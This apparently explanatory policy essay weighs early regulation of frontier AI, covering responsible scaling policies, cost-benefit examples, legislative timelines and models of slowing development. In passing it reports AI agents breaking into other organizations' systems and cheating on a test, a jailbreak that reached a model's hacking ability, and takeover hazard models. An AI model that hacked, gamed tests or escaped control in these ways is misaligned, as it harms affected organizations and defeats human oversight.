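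The argument has some force. Christiano himself thought that pausing large training runs only in the West would have ambiguous effects, partly because development might move to places with laxer rules. But the new condition could also mean that nobody ever pauses, because when several companies are nearly level, each can reasonably believe that it isn't far enough ahead to stop.

Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) introduced as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, also added new duties. The company now publishes detailed safety goals and regular risk reports, including the August report that METR criticized. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request outside reviews of these reports. Anthropic also clarified that month that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but this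 does not oblige it to do so.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change, notes that the company could always revise the policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for this.

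A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that Anthropic's employees had never described the commitment to them as conditional on what competitors did. If it had been, the company could have said so plainly. The summary at the start of version 2.2 supports the commenter, since it describes the commitment without mentioning competitors. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely also believe it broke its word.

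Amodei was still defending the change in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his public reply to a critic, in which he argued that the company needed the flexibility. He also listed costly choices it had made for safety, such as delaying the release of Mythos.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases because of what competitors might do. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The institute wants Anthropic to restore its commitment and replace vague thresholds with measurable ones tied to the level of risk.

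The institute noted that several companies now say they would support a pause, but only if rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that everyone could verify. The companies have not defined what would start or end such a pause, or who would decide.

The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, but it gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, so it was not singling the company out. It stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before OpenAI twice paused some of its work. Those pauses show that a company may stop without having firmly promised to, but they were temporary and came after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organizations' systems.

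The history of these promises supports Christiano's doubts about voluntary policies and strengthens his case for regulation. Anthropic dropped its commitment after two years and five months, and gave the absence of regulation as one of its reasons.

### The evidence dilemma

In the International AI Safety Reports, Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, on limited evidence, their rules may be ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, and it may even be too late to reduce the risk. Faster AI progress worsens the dilemma because new abilities can arrive before researchers have studied the previous ones.

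A warning helps only if it leaves enough time to respond. If a clear sign appears a year before a catastrophe and a law takes two years to pass and enforce, the law comes too late. Faster AI research would shorten the time between the warning and the catastrophe without doing much to speed up lawmaking or enforcement.

The 2025 edition describes two approaches that might ease the dilemma. One is to agree in advance on protections that take effect when new evidence of danger appears, as in a responsible scaling policy. The other is to require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it.

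If a test is inconclusive, a company that needs protections only after a test shows danger can carry on, while a company that has to show that its model is safe must stop or add protections. Anthropic took the second, more cautious approach with Claude Opus 4. As models become too capable for the tests to assess, this approach will catch more models that are dangerous, but it will also hold back more that are safe.

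Governments can avoid much of the dilemma by first requiring companies to share what they know. Mowshowitz, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for METR's full assessment and the evidence behind it. Anthropic is concerned that the details could help other developers go faster. That is a reason not to publish them, but officials could still read them in confidence. If the evidence were reassuring, the demand would have done little harm.

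## Is a small early risk reason enough to regulate now?

Asking companies to share what they know costs little. Christiano's conclusion went further: a competent state would start regulating immediately, with rules that bind developers. A real early risk isn't enough to support that. The argument needs four premises:

1. The chance of a catastrophe within a few years is not negligible.
2. The harm may be irreversible, so a government can't let it happen once and then correct the mistake.
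3. Rules take years to work, so a government that starts once the danger is obvious may be too late.
4. Rules written now can lower the risk at an acceptable cost.

People who debate early regulation usually argue about the first premise. The fourth can matter just as much.

### A worked example

Suppose a country faces a 1% chance, spread evenly over the next five years, of an AI catastrophe that kills 1 million of its people. US agencies usually value a life at about $10 million when they weigh safety rules, as the economist Charles Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* At that value, the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A new law takes two years to start working, which leaves three fifths of the risk for it to act on, and it then removes a tenth of what is left. Its expected benefit is

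1% × 60% × 10% × $10 trillion = $6 billion

If the law costs $2 billion, it is worth passing. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Expected benefit | Cost | Worth passing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $6 billion | $2 billion | Yes |
| The early risk is 0.1% | $0.6 billion | $2 billion | No |
| The harm is $100 billion of damage that people can repair | $0.06 billion | $2 billion | No |
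| The law takes four years to work | $2 billion | $2 billion | Break-even |
| The law removes only a hundredth of the remaining risk | $0.6 billion | $2 billion | No |
| The law is much more expensive | $6 billion | $20 billion | No |

A higher death toll can offset a lower probability. If the catastrophe killed 100 million people, the benefit would be $6 billion even at a risk of 0.01%.

The law's effect on the risk is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. The biology experts who forecast epidemics expected strong safeguards to cut the risk by almost three quarters, but they assumed that governments and companies had adopted those safeguards. A real law might have loopholes or go unenforced. Gan points out that the effect of proposals to slow development is similarly uncertain, because it depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. A law could even raise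 the risk by taking safety staff away from more useful work. If it raised the remaining risk by 5%, the country would lose $3 billion on top of the cost of the law.

The example compares a law with no law, but the choice between regulating now and regulating later also depends on warnings. Suppose all the danger falls in the fourth and fifth years, and a clear sign of it appears at the end of the second. A law begun today would be working in time and worth $10 billion, while one begun when the sign appeared would miss the fourth year and be worth only $5 billion. A government that could impose the same rule in a day could wait for the sign and lose nothing.

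### How long laws take

The European Union's AI Act has been slow to take effect. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, it became law in August 2024, and the Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate those models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers.

American states have moved faster, with narrower laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) give the laws' main effective dates.

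| Law | Start of the process | When the main duties or powers begin | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Proposed April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| California's SB 53 | Introduced January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| New York's RAISE Act | Introduced March 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| Illinois's SB 315, independent audits | Signed July 2026 | 2028 | About 1 year 6 months after signing |

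The one-year figure for California somewhat understates how long the state took. Its legislature had passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Counting from the introduction of that bill, California took almost two years to enact a law, and that law mainly requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The EU took much longer, partly because its Act covers many other uses of AI, from hiring to medical devices.

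The United States has no comparable federal law. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog estimated that a federal rule to slow AI development would take four to six years to become enforceable. After Congress passes a law, an agency needs money and staff. It then usually spends 12 to 24 months publishing a draft rule, answering comments and issuing the final version, which companies can then challenge in court.

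The commenter's estimate looks high for a government that treats the matter as urgent. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act about eight months after the energy company Enron collapsed, and the Dodd-Frank Act 22 months after the bank Lehman Brothers failed. With time added for rulemaking, the total is roughly two to four years. Another commenter replied that Congress can pass emergency bills within days, as it did after the attacks of September 11, 2001. But all of these laws followed a disaster, so acting this quickly would help little if the first disaster is the one a government most needs to prevent.

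### The one-day alternative

The US government has shown that it can act on a frontier model without passing a law. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for every customer to comply.

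Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order as an "is-informed" letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department uses such letters to tell a company privately that it needs a license for a particular export. The legal basis was most likely a 2018 export control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The department had often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly.

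The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Mythos 5 is a powerful hacking model, and Fable 5 is a public version with more safeguards. Researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had found a way to reach some of the hacking ability through Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the method had found only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases of frontier models.

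The department lifted the order on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to tell officials about malicious activity, to find and repair security weaknesses, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, DW reported.

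The episode weakens the third premise, since a government with existing powers can stop public access to a model within hours. There is still a case for a law. The order depended on customers' and employees' nationality, so American staff could presumably have kept using the models inside Anthropic, where much of the danger of losing control would arise. The government also never published the order or its reasons, so other developers had to guess what would trigger the next one. Just Security concludes that without broader safety rules, the department may have no option but to issue more one-off private orders.

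Forecasters expect more government restrictions, but perhaps not soon. In the LEAP survey that closed two days before the June order, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the order did not count because both models had already been released.

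Some who expected an early restriction pointed to the EU's new powers. Others thought governments wouldn't need to act because companies would restrain themselves, or that governments would keep regulating products after release, as they usually do. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier and thought AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027. If that is right, a 25% chance of a restriction by 2028 is low.

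### Amodei's change of position

In June, the same month as the order, Dario Amodei argued in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous models. This was a change for Anthropic, which had mostly supported laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. It had backed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

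Amodei gives two reasons for having started with disclosure. In 2023 and 2024, he thought AI might eventually help someone build a biological weapon or act dangerously on its own, but nobody knew exactly what form those risks would take or how to test for them. Detailed rules might have created a lot of paperwork and missed the real danger. His second reason is that few politicians or companies would have supported strict rules, because AI still looked like an ordinary consumer product.

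He had seen the first problem inside Anthropic. He writes that when a company commits to a fixed list of safety requirements, the ones that matter very little can easily take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. A law is much harder to change than a company's own policy.

What changed his mind was mainly Claude Mythos Preview, which he thinks proved that frontier models can threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. He expects biological risks to follow soon, and serious risks from AI acting by itself perhaps not long after that. He now compares frontier models to airplanes and wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they can carry passengers. His proposal has these main parts:

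- Independent testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computation.
- They would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three.
- The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk from one of those four, with protections against political favoritism.
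- Developers would have to secure their models' weights and promptly report serious incidents.

This only partly supports Christiano. Amodei thinks waiting was right in 2023, when Christiano thought a competent state would already have been acting. But Amodei also worries that the steps governments are taking in 2026 are at least a year behind AI's progress. By his account, waiting for clearer evidence led to better-aimed proposals, but they came late.

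Christiano and Amodei might both be right about 2023, since a government could have started regulating then without writing detailed safety requirements. It could have hired technical staff, set up a testing body and passed a law granting a general power to act, then chosen the tests later.

### What waiting can teach

Economists have studied when to hold back a new technology that might prove harmful. Their answers depend mainly on whether people can undo the harm and how they find out about it.

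In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society learns about a technology's dangers as time passes, however widely people use it, and that some industries that adopt it can't go back if it turns out to be harmful. The best course in their model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up only once a disaster looks unlikely. A more productive technology can justify slower adoption, because its misuse would do more damage and the loss from a short delay would be small compared with its long-run benefits.

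*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Joshua Gans, 2024) assumes the opposite, that people discover harms only by using the technology. Faster adoption then has the extra benefit of revealing harms sooner. If people can also stop using the technology once they find a problem, it can be worth adopting widely even when the expected harm is larger than the expected benefit.

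In Gans's model, the chance of harm must be lower to justify adopting AI everywhere at once if adoption is irreversible. Suppose the possible harm is ten times the benefit and the future counts for 90% as much as the present. If there were nothing to learn, AI would be worth adopting as long as the chance of harm was below 10%. With learning, that limit rises above 10% if adoption is reversible, but if it is irreversible, adopting AI everywhere at once is best only when the chance of harm is below about 5.5%.

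The argument for learning by use is strong for the harms Gans had in mind, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, but nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe this way. People could still learn from earlier, smaller failures, as they did from the 2026 agent incidents, but only if somebody reports and studies them.

Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for both kinds of learning and assumes that the developer knows more than the regulator and cares less about harm to others. In this model, a limit on how fast the technology can grow, which the regulator tightens or loosens as evidence arrives, gives the best worst-case result. It is also the only rule with that result that the regulator would always have reason to keep following.

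Their model leaves out foreign rivals and assumes that the regulator can see how far the technology has advanced, which METR's experience at Anthropic suggests is difficult. Its most useful lesson for an early law is that restraint now is valuable because it preserves the choice to stop later, but only if the government can stop the technology when evidence of danger appears.

### How much is worth paying?

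Critics of early regulation sometimes object that a 1% chance of disaster can't justify unlimited cost, because if it did, a government would have to spend everything it had on every imaginable danger. They are right that the cost needs a limit, and standard methods for valuing safety provide one.

If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a roughly 0.3% risk of death. The calculation counts only people alive today, so it doesn't depend on any view about future generations.

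Jones then builds a model to find the best level of spending on reducing AI's existential risk. It assumes that the risk is 1%, that no amount of spending can remove half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the best level is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level averages 8.1%. In a third of them it is zero, because the risk is tiny or the spending hardly reduces it.

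These results seem far too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person and, in the model, lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to compare ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption. On the same assumptions, even spending the first year's GDP would not be worthwhile, because it would cost $85,000 a person for about $25,000 worth of safety.

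Jones made a simpler point in an interview with Dave Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school. He said that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and that even a 1% risk justifies economically large action. This still holds for measures that work well for their price. If the same reduction in risk cost a tenth as much, $8,500 would buy $25,000 worth of safety.

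In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2025) find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid even a risk near the low end of AI experts' estimates. But that figure is for making AI completely safe, which no law could guarantee.

The same method works for the forecasts of early risk. With a 25% chance of rapid progress, LEAP's answers implied about a 0.3% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030. For each person, that is at least a 0.03% risk of death, and removing it would be worth $3,000. A law that removed only a hundredth of that risk would be worth $30 a person, or about $10 billion across the United States. Reporting rules and audits would probably cost far less than that. A rule with the same effect that cost 1% of US GDP, more than $310 billion a year, would cost far more than it was worth.

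### Rules aimed at the wrong danger

The EU's AI law shows how rules drafted early can omit systems that later become important. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and lawmakers had to add such rules while the EU was already considering the bill.

A supporter of early action can point to the same history. Because a bill already existed, the EU could add the new rules to it, and by August 2026 it had enforcement powers that the United States still lacked. If the EU had started only after ChatGPT's release and taken as long, it would not have had those powers until 2028.

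Early rules can also be hard to remove. Companies build departments around them, and officials rarely volunteer to give up a power. Amodei calls the underlying problem the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. An expiry date would force lawmakers to review an early rule. Lawmakers could also put the goal in the law and let an agency choose the tests, since an agency can change them faster than a legislature can. That makes mistakes easier to fix but gives the agency more power.

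Some legal requirements apply even if lawmakers fail to predict the danger. A requirement to report serious incidents, unlike a requirement to run one particular biological test, would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face whether or not lawmakers had imagined an AI agent cheating on a test.

### Who gains from regulation?

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed a later plan of Amodei's as "regulatory capture". He meant that a leading company would be using the law to protect itself from competitors. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* had predicted that the essay would bring such accusations.

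The worry is reasonable, because the cost of complying with a rule often doesn't grow with the size of the company. A rule that costs $50 million a year to comply with takes a tenth of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but a thousandth of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. Large companies can also afford to help write the technical standards, and may write them to suit their own methods.

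Thresholds solve part of this problem by exempting smaller developers. New York's publishing and reporting duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei's tests would apply only above a certain amount of computation. Neither would affect a start-up far below the threshold. But a company just below it would have a reason to stay there, and such companies are the most likely to challenge the leaders. Governments could reduce the advantage of size by charging for tests in proportion to revenue and by preventing developers from choosing their own testers.

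Amodei's commercial interest is a reason to examine his proposal closely, but it isn't evidence about how large the risk is. Christiano, Bengio and many others without a frontier company to protect have also asked for binding rules.

Governments can also abuse these powers. After the June order, some people suspected that the Trump administration was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labeled a supply chain risk in February. Nobody outside the government could check, because the order was secret. Anthropic responded by asking for a government power to block unsafe models that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had an obvious reason to say so, having just lost access to its best product, but the point is sound, because governments seem likely to intervene in an emergency with or without a law, and a law passed beforehand can set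 public criteria and allow an appeal.

### Delayed benefits

AI could also save many lives, and some of those people would die if a rule delayed it. Suppose AI would prevent 1 million deaths a year through better medicine. A one-month delay would then lead to about 83,000 deaths. To prevent as many deaths on average as it caused, the delay would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity by about 0.01 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill 1 million people, the chance would have to fall by more than 8 percentage points.

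A short delay is therefore easy to justify if it lowers the risk of an enormous catastrophe, but very hard to justify if it only lowers the risk of a smaller one.

Economic models differ on how much risk AI's benefits could justify. In Growiec and Prettner's baseline, very powerful AI raises economic growth to 30% a year, yet is worth creating only if the one-time risk of extinction is below 0.28%. Jones earlier found that much larger risks can be acceptable if AI also helps people live longer. Both calculations treat AI as something society either creates or gives up, but society would lose far less from a rule that delays a model by a few weeks than from giving up AI.

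Amodei wants stricter regulation of frontier models but faster approval of the products they help to invent. American and European drug regulators typically take seven to eight years to approve a drug, and he thinks a sharp rise in AI-designed medicines would overwhelm them. He suggests that they decide now what evidence they would need to accept an AI simulation in place of some animal tests or parts of a clinical trial. If those reforms shortened the approval of good drugs by even a few months, they could save more time than a few weeks of safety testing on AI models would take. But the two policies need separate laws, and a government could easily pass only one.

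### Cheap measures and costly ones

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "regulation" as a single thing. The costs in this table are rough judgments.

| Measure | Cost if the risk proves small | What it adds if the risk is real |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on serious incidents and on models used only inside companies | Staff time, and some risk of leaks | Officials learn of dangers they would otherwise miss |
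| Independent audits | Fees, staff time and access to secrets | Someone checks companies' statements about their own safety |
| Government plans and drills for an AI emergency | A small team | A faster and less confused response |
| A legal power to block a model, held ready | Little until somebody uses it, but it could be abused | Action within days, under known rules |
| Mandatory testing before each major release | Weeks of delay, and a burden on companies near the threshold | Testers can catch some dangers before the public has access |
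| Limits on training or a long pause | Large delayed benefits, and possibly a lost lead over rivals such as China | Dangerous models may arrive later, or after better protections |

In the worked example, the law could remove at most $60 billion of expected harm. An audit system that cost $500 million over the period would pay for itself by removing less than 1% of the remaining risk. A pause that cost $150 billion could not pay for itself. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, the limit would be $6 trillion, and the pause would pay for itself by removing 2.5% of the risk.

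Reporting rules are inexpensive, but a report improves safety only if someone reads it and has the power to respond. California's governor can receive an alarming incident report and still have no clear authority to stop a training run. Reporting rules and a reserve power to intervene are therefore more useful together than separately.

Access for outside evaluators has a similar problem. METR's access to Anthropic was voluntary, and another commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that a company could withdraw such access just when the findings became inconvenient. Bank examiners have a legal right to enter banks, and giving AI evaluators the same right at AI companies would cost little more than the voluntary arrangement does now.

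A small early risk is enough to justify the first four measures if each has even a slight effect. It can justify mandatory testing if the tests are quick and catch real dangers. It can justify a costly limit on development only if the possible harm is enormous and there is good reason to think the limit would work.

The case for starting now is strongest for the reserve power. A government can hire auditors or write an emergency plan within months, but it may need years to pass a statute that gives it clear authority over frontier models, and it has to do most of that work before anyone knows whether the power will be needed.

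## How much would slowing development reduce the risk, and at what cost?

A legal power to slow AI development is useful only if slowing it makes people safer, and researchers disagree widely about how much safer it would make them. In 2023, Christiano guessed that very good responsible scaling policies could cut the risk tenfold. He wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that a lasting, enforced global pause would cut it further if it also covered computing hardware. But he thought such a pause would be hard to achieve and have major downsides, so he didn't want it to be the only option.

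A commenter on the post called the tenfold figure "wild" and expected even a strong international treaty to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe only from about 60% to about 50%. A tenfold cut would lower it to 6%. A participant in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* thought a fivefold cut might be achievable.

Part of the disagreement was about what counted as a very good policy. The commenter had in mind roughly the best 5% of policies that people could realistically hope for, which might lead to a pause of a few years. Christiano was imagining international regulation, with export controls on countries that refused to join and a much longer pause if AI proved very hard to make safe.

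The bigger disagreement was about how hard it is to make AI safe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a few more years of alignment work would not prevent a catastrophe because the problem is too difficult, a 10% chance that they would prevent one, and a 40% chance that no catastrophe happens even without them. A treaty that delays AI by those years would lower the risk from 60% to 50%. If the chance that the extra years would fail were only 6%, and the chance that they would succeed were 54%, the same treaty would lower the risk from 60% to 6%.

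Christiano thought the most careful safety effort could be about a thousand times as large as a minimal one, and that the difference would matter a great deal. A commenter at first doubted that a thousandfold increase would remove more than about 5% of the risk, but later thought 20% was a reasonable estimate.

Christiano was sympathetic to the idea that more than a tenth of the risk came from cases where developers would have to build AI in a completely different way. He thought strict rules could still help in those cases by making the dangerous way impractical. If nobody could find a safe way, he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that the world could hold off for many years, until better institutions or other technologies arrived.

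By the end of the exchange, the commenter had raised their estimate of the benefit of very good RSPs from about 1.15-fold to about 1.25-fold. In March 2026, they noted that they no longer agreed with the forecast of 60% to 50%, but gave no new figure.

Christiano's tenfold cut also excluded the 15% chance he had separately given that people would ruin the future in some other way during a period of very fast technological change, for example by creating a permanent dystopia. He told a reader that he didn't think an RSP could address such risks, and that very few AI policies would.

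### Four ways to slow down

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They did not specify when those tools should be used.

A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four options for the United States:

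- **A temporary pause.** Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training new models.
- **Minimum shares of computing power.** For example, companies would use at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable.
- **A delay before using new models for research.** Companies could do AI research only with models that had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
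- **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, which would have to stay below a limit such as a 1% existential risk per month.

The AI Futures Project sees the pause as a stopgap that a government could impose with almost no preparation. It would then have the government move to either the minimum shares or the delay, and finally to the limit on risk.

A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, because much research does both. The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish the code and results from their safety share, with a few exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its models would then be paying for work that helped its competitors. But too much openness could make the research less useful, because companies would avoid testing their secret methods. The project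 suggests starting with a share of about 5% and raising it if the arrangement works.

The delay slows progress a lot if new models greatly speed up research, and hardly at all if they don't. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should therefore expect it to slow progress very little, which gives the delay an unusual political advantage.

The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run limit on risk would be best, because companies could meet it in ways other than slowing down. They could monitor their AI more closely or choose a less efficient design whose reasoning people can follow. But companies would pressure the assessors, and a government could use biased assessments to punish a company it disliked. Checking how a company divides its computing power involves much less judgment than assessing risk.

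### Where the 1% limit comes from

The AI Futures Project illustrates the limit with an 18-month takeoff that starts from the Automated Coder. In this example, the takeoff carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed. The limit lowers that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

A 40% chance corresponds to a total hazard of 0.51, since 1 − e^(−0.51) is 0.40. Dividing 0.51 among three companies and 18 months gives 0.0095, or about 1% per company per month.

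This calculation assumes that the takeoff still lasts 18 months, but the regulation is supposed to lengthen it. If the takeoff lasted 30 months, the limit would have to be about 0.6% a month to keep the total risk at 40%. With a limit of 1% a month, the total risk could reach 59%.

All these numbers are illustrative. The AI Futures Project is very uncertain about both how fast a takeoff would be and how hard alignment is. It also admits that 1% a month is enormously high by ordinary safety standards. US aviation rules, for example, require the chance of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per hour of flight.

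### What the extra time has to achieve

Gan's model shows what would have to be true for a slowdown to reduce the risk this much. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%, and the total doubles every six months. The hazard rate is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

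where S is the stock of safety knowledge that the company has built up.

A steady slowdown increases the total state hazard, because the company spends longer at each level of capability, but doesn't change the total step hazard. It therefore makes a catastrophe more likely unless safety research raises S fast enough to offset the longer exposure.

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard. Gan chose the value that would reproduce the AI Futures Project's fall in risk from 75% to 40%, treating the regulation as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff. On that assumption, each month of safety research at its usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. After a year, 36% of the later hazard remains, which lowers the total from 1.39 to 0.49. The hazard during the pause adds 0.02, bringing it to 0.51.

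Gan then compared several rules, each set to delay progress by a year. The table shows the chance of catastrophe during the takeoff both if safety research is as productive as Gan assumed and if it is only a quarter as productive. The risk at full speed is 75% in both cases.

| Rule | Risk if safety research works as assumed | Risk if it is a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 16% | 60% |
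| Pause, with the freed computing power used for safety research | 20% | 54% |
| Pause, with all computing power used for customers | 63% | 69% |
| Limit on monthly risk | 65% | More than 99% |
| Delay before using new models for research | 68% | 87% |

How companies use the extra time matters at least as much as how long it lasts. The minimum shares in the first row cut capability research to 7.7% of computing power, raise safety research to 25% and stretch the takeoff to 30 months. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the same cut in capability research but leaves safety research at 5%. The takeoff still lasts 30 months, but the risk is 47%, compared with 16% in the first row.

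The limit on monthly risk does badly because companies in this version of the model develop at full speed until they reach it. They slow down only then, with dangerous AI systems already in use. If safety research is weak, keeping the delay to a year requires a much looser limit, so companies spend the extra months with systems that are very dangerous even over a single month. Keeping the original limit would delay progress by 52 months and still leave a risk of about 95%, because even a smaller monthly risk adds up over that time.

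If safety research achieves nothing, the minimum shares raise the risk from 75% to about 80%, and the delay on new models raises it to about 92%. A year's pause at the start still lowers the risk by almost five percentage points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company later passes through the most dangerous levels more quickly. That benefit could disappear if moving faster made each step more dangerous.

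### Learning before going further

A company can meet the same monthly limit much more safely if it prepares before reaching it. In Gan's most protective plan, the company uses all its computing power for safety research for a year, then follows its original path of development a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, leaving seven eighths for safety research.

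This plan leaves a 2% risk of catastrophe if safety research is as productive as Gan assumed, and an 8% risk if it is only 69% as productive. Comparing that 8% with the 75% risk of developing at full speed slightly understates the plan's benefit, because the full-speed risk would also be higher if safety research were less productive.

Under the plan, customers receive nothing for the first 30 months, but they lose only 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The five-year loss is low because computing power and the quality of AI grow so fast that services over five years are worth almost 14 times as much as services over the first two.

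A version that sacrifices fewer services spends seven and a half months on safety research alone and then gives customers about 39% of computing power. It reduces services by 4.1% over five years, and by about half over the first two. The risk is again 8%, but only if safety research is as productive as Gan assumed.

No plan can meet both the monthly hazard limit and the one-year limit on delay if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the monthly limit. The company would have to halve it almost six times, and each halving takes at least 2.9 months with all its computing power on safety. That adds up to at least about 17 months, which fits into the 30 available, but at half the assumed productivity the minimum would be about 34.

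The exact results depend on some generous assumptions. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling however little the company earns, but a real company with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to buy chips. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI matches top experts at virtually all mental work, and that safety knowledge gained from early models keeps its full value for later ones. If half of that knowledge were lost, the most protective plan would work only if safety research were slightly more productive than Gan assumes.

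Productive safety research is still needed if the starting risk is lower. Gan repeated the calculation with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, tightening the monthly limit in proportion, and the thresholds stayed at 57% and 69% each time. The original, looser limit would be much easier to meet, but a regulator who kept it would be promising much less protection.

### The cost of delay in lives

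In his 2026 work on when to create superintelligence, Nick Bostrom considers deaths during a delay, which Gan's measure of lost services leaves out. He compares creating superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who would otherwise die. Without much better medicine, almost everyone alive today will eventually die of disease or old age, so any delay means that some people who might have been saved will die.

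About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of the world's population. If superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, a rough estimate is that a year's delay would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to save as many living people as would die because of the delay.

In Gan's scenario, a good year-long slowdown lowers the risk of losing control of AI by more than 50 percentage points, so it would be worthwhile even if only a small share of AI takeovers killed everyone. But someone who puts the extinction risk at 1% would need the year to remove almost three quarters of that risk to justify the slowdown. A person who also cares about future generations would accept a longer delay, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

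The assumption that AI would prevent every death is extreme. If it prevented only a tenth of them, the required reduction would fall to 0.07 points. Supporters of a fast path therefore need to believe that AI will soon bring enormous medical benefits, and that either the risk is fairly low or delay would do little to reduce it.

### When should a slowdown begin?

Some people who support a pause would not start it yet. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve itself, wrote in a forum discussion that he would choose an international pause in two years over one now. He thought AI might by then be able to help so much with safety and other problems that the pause could plausibly be ten times as useful. But he worried that arguing over the exact date could make any pause less likely.

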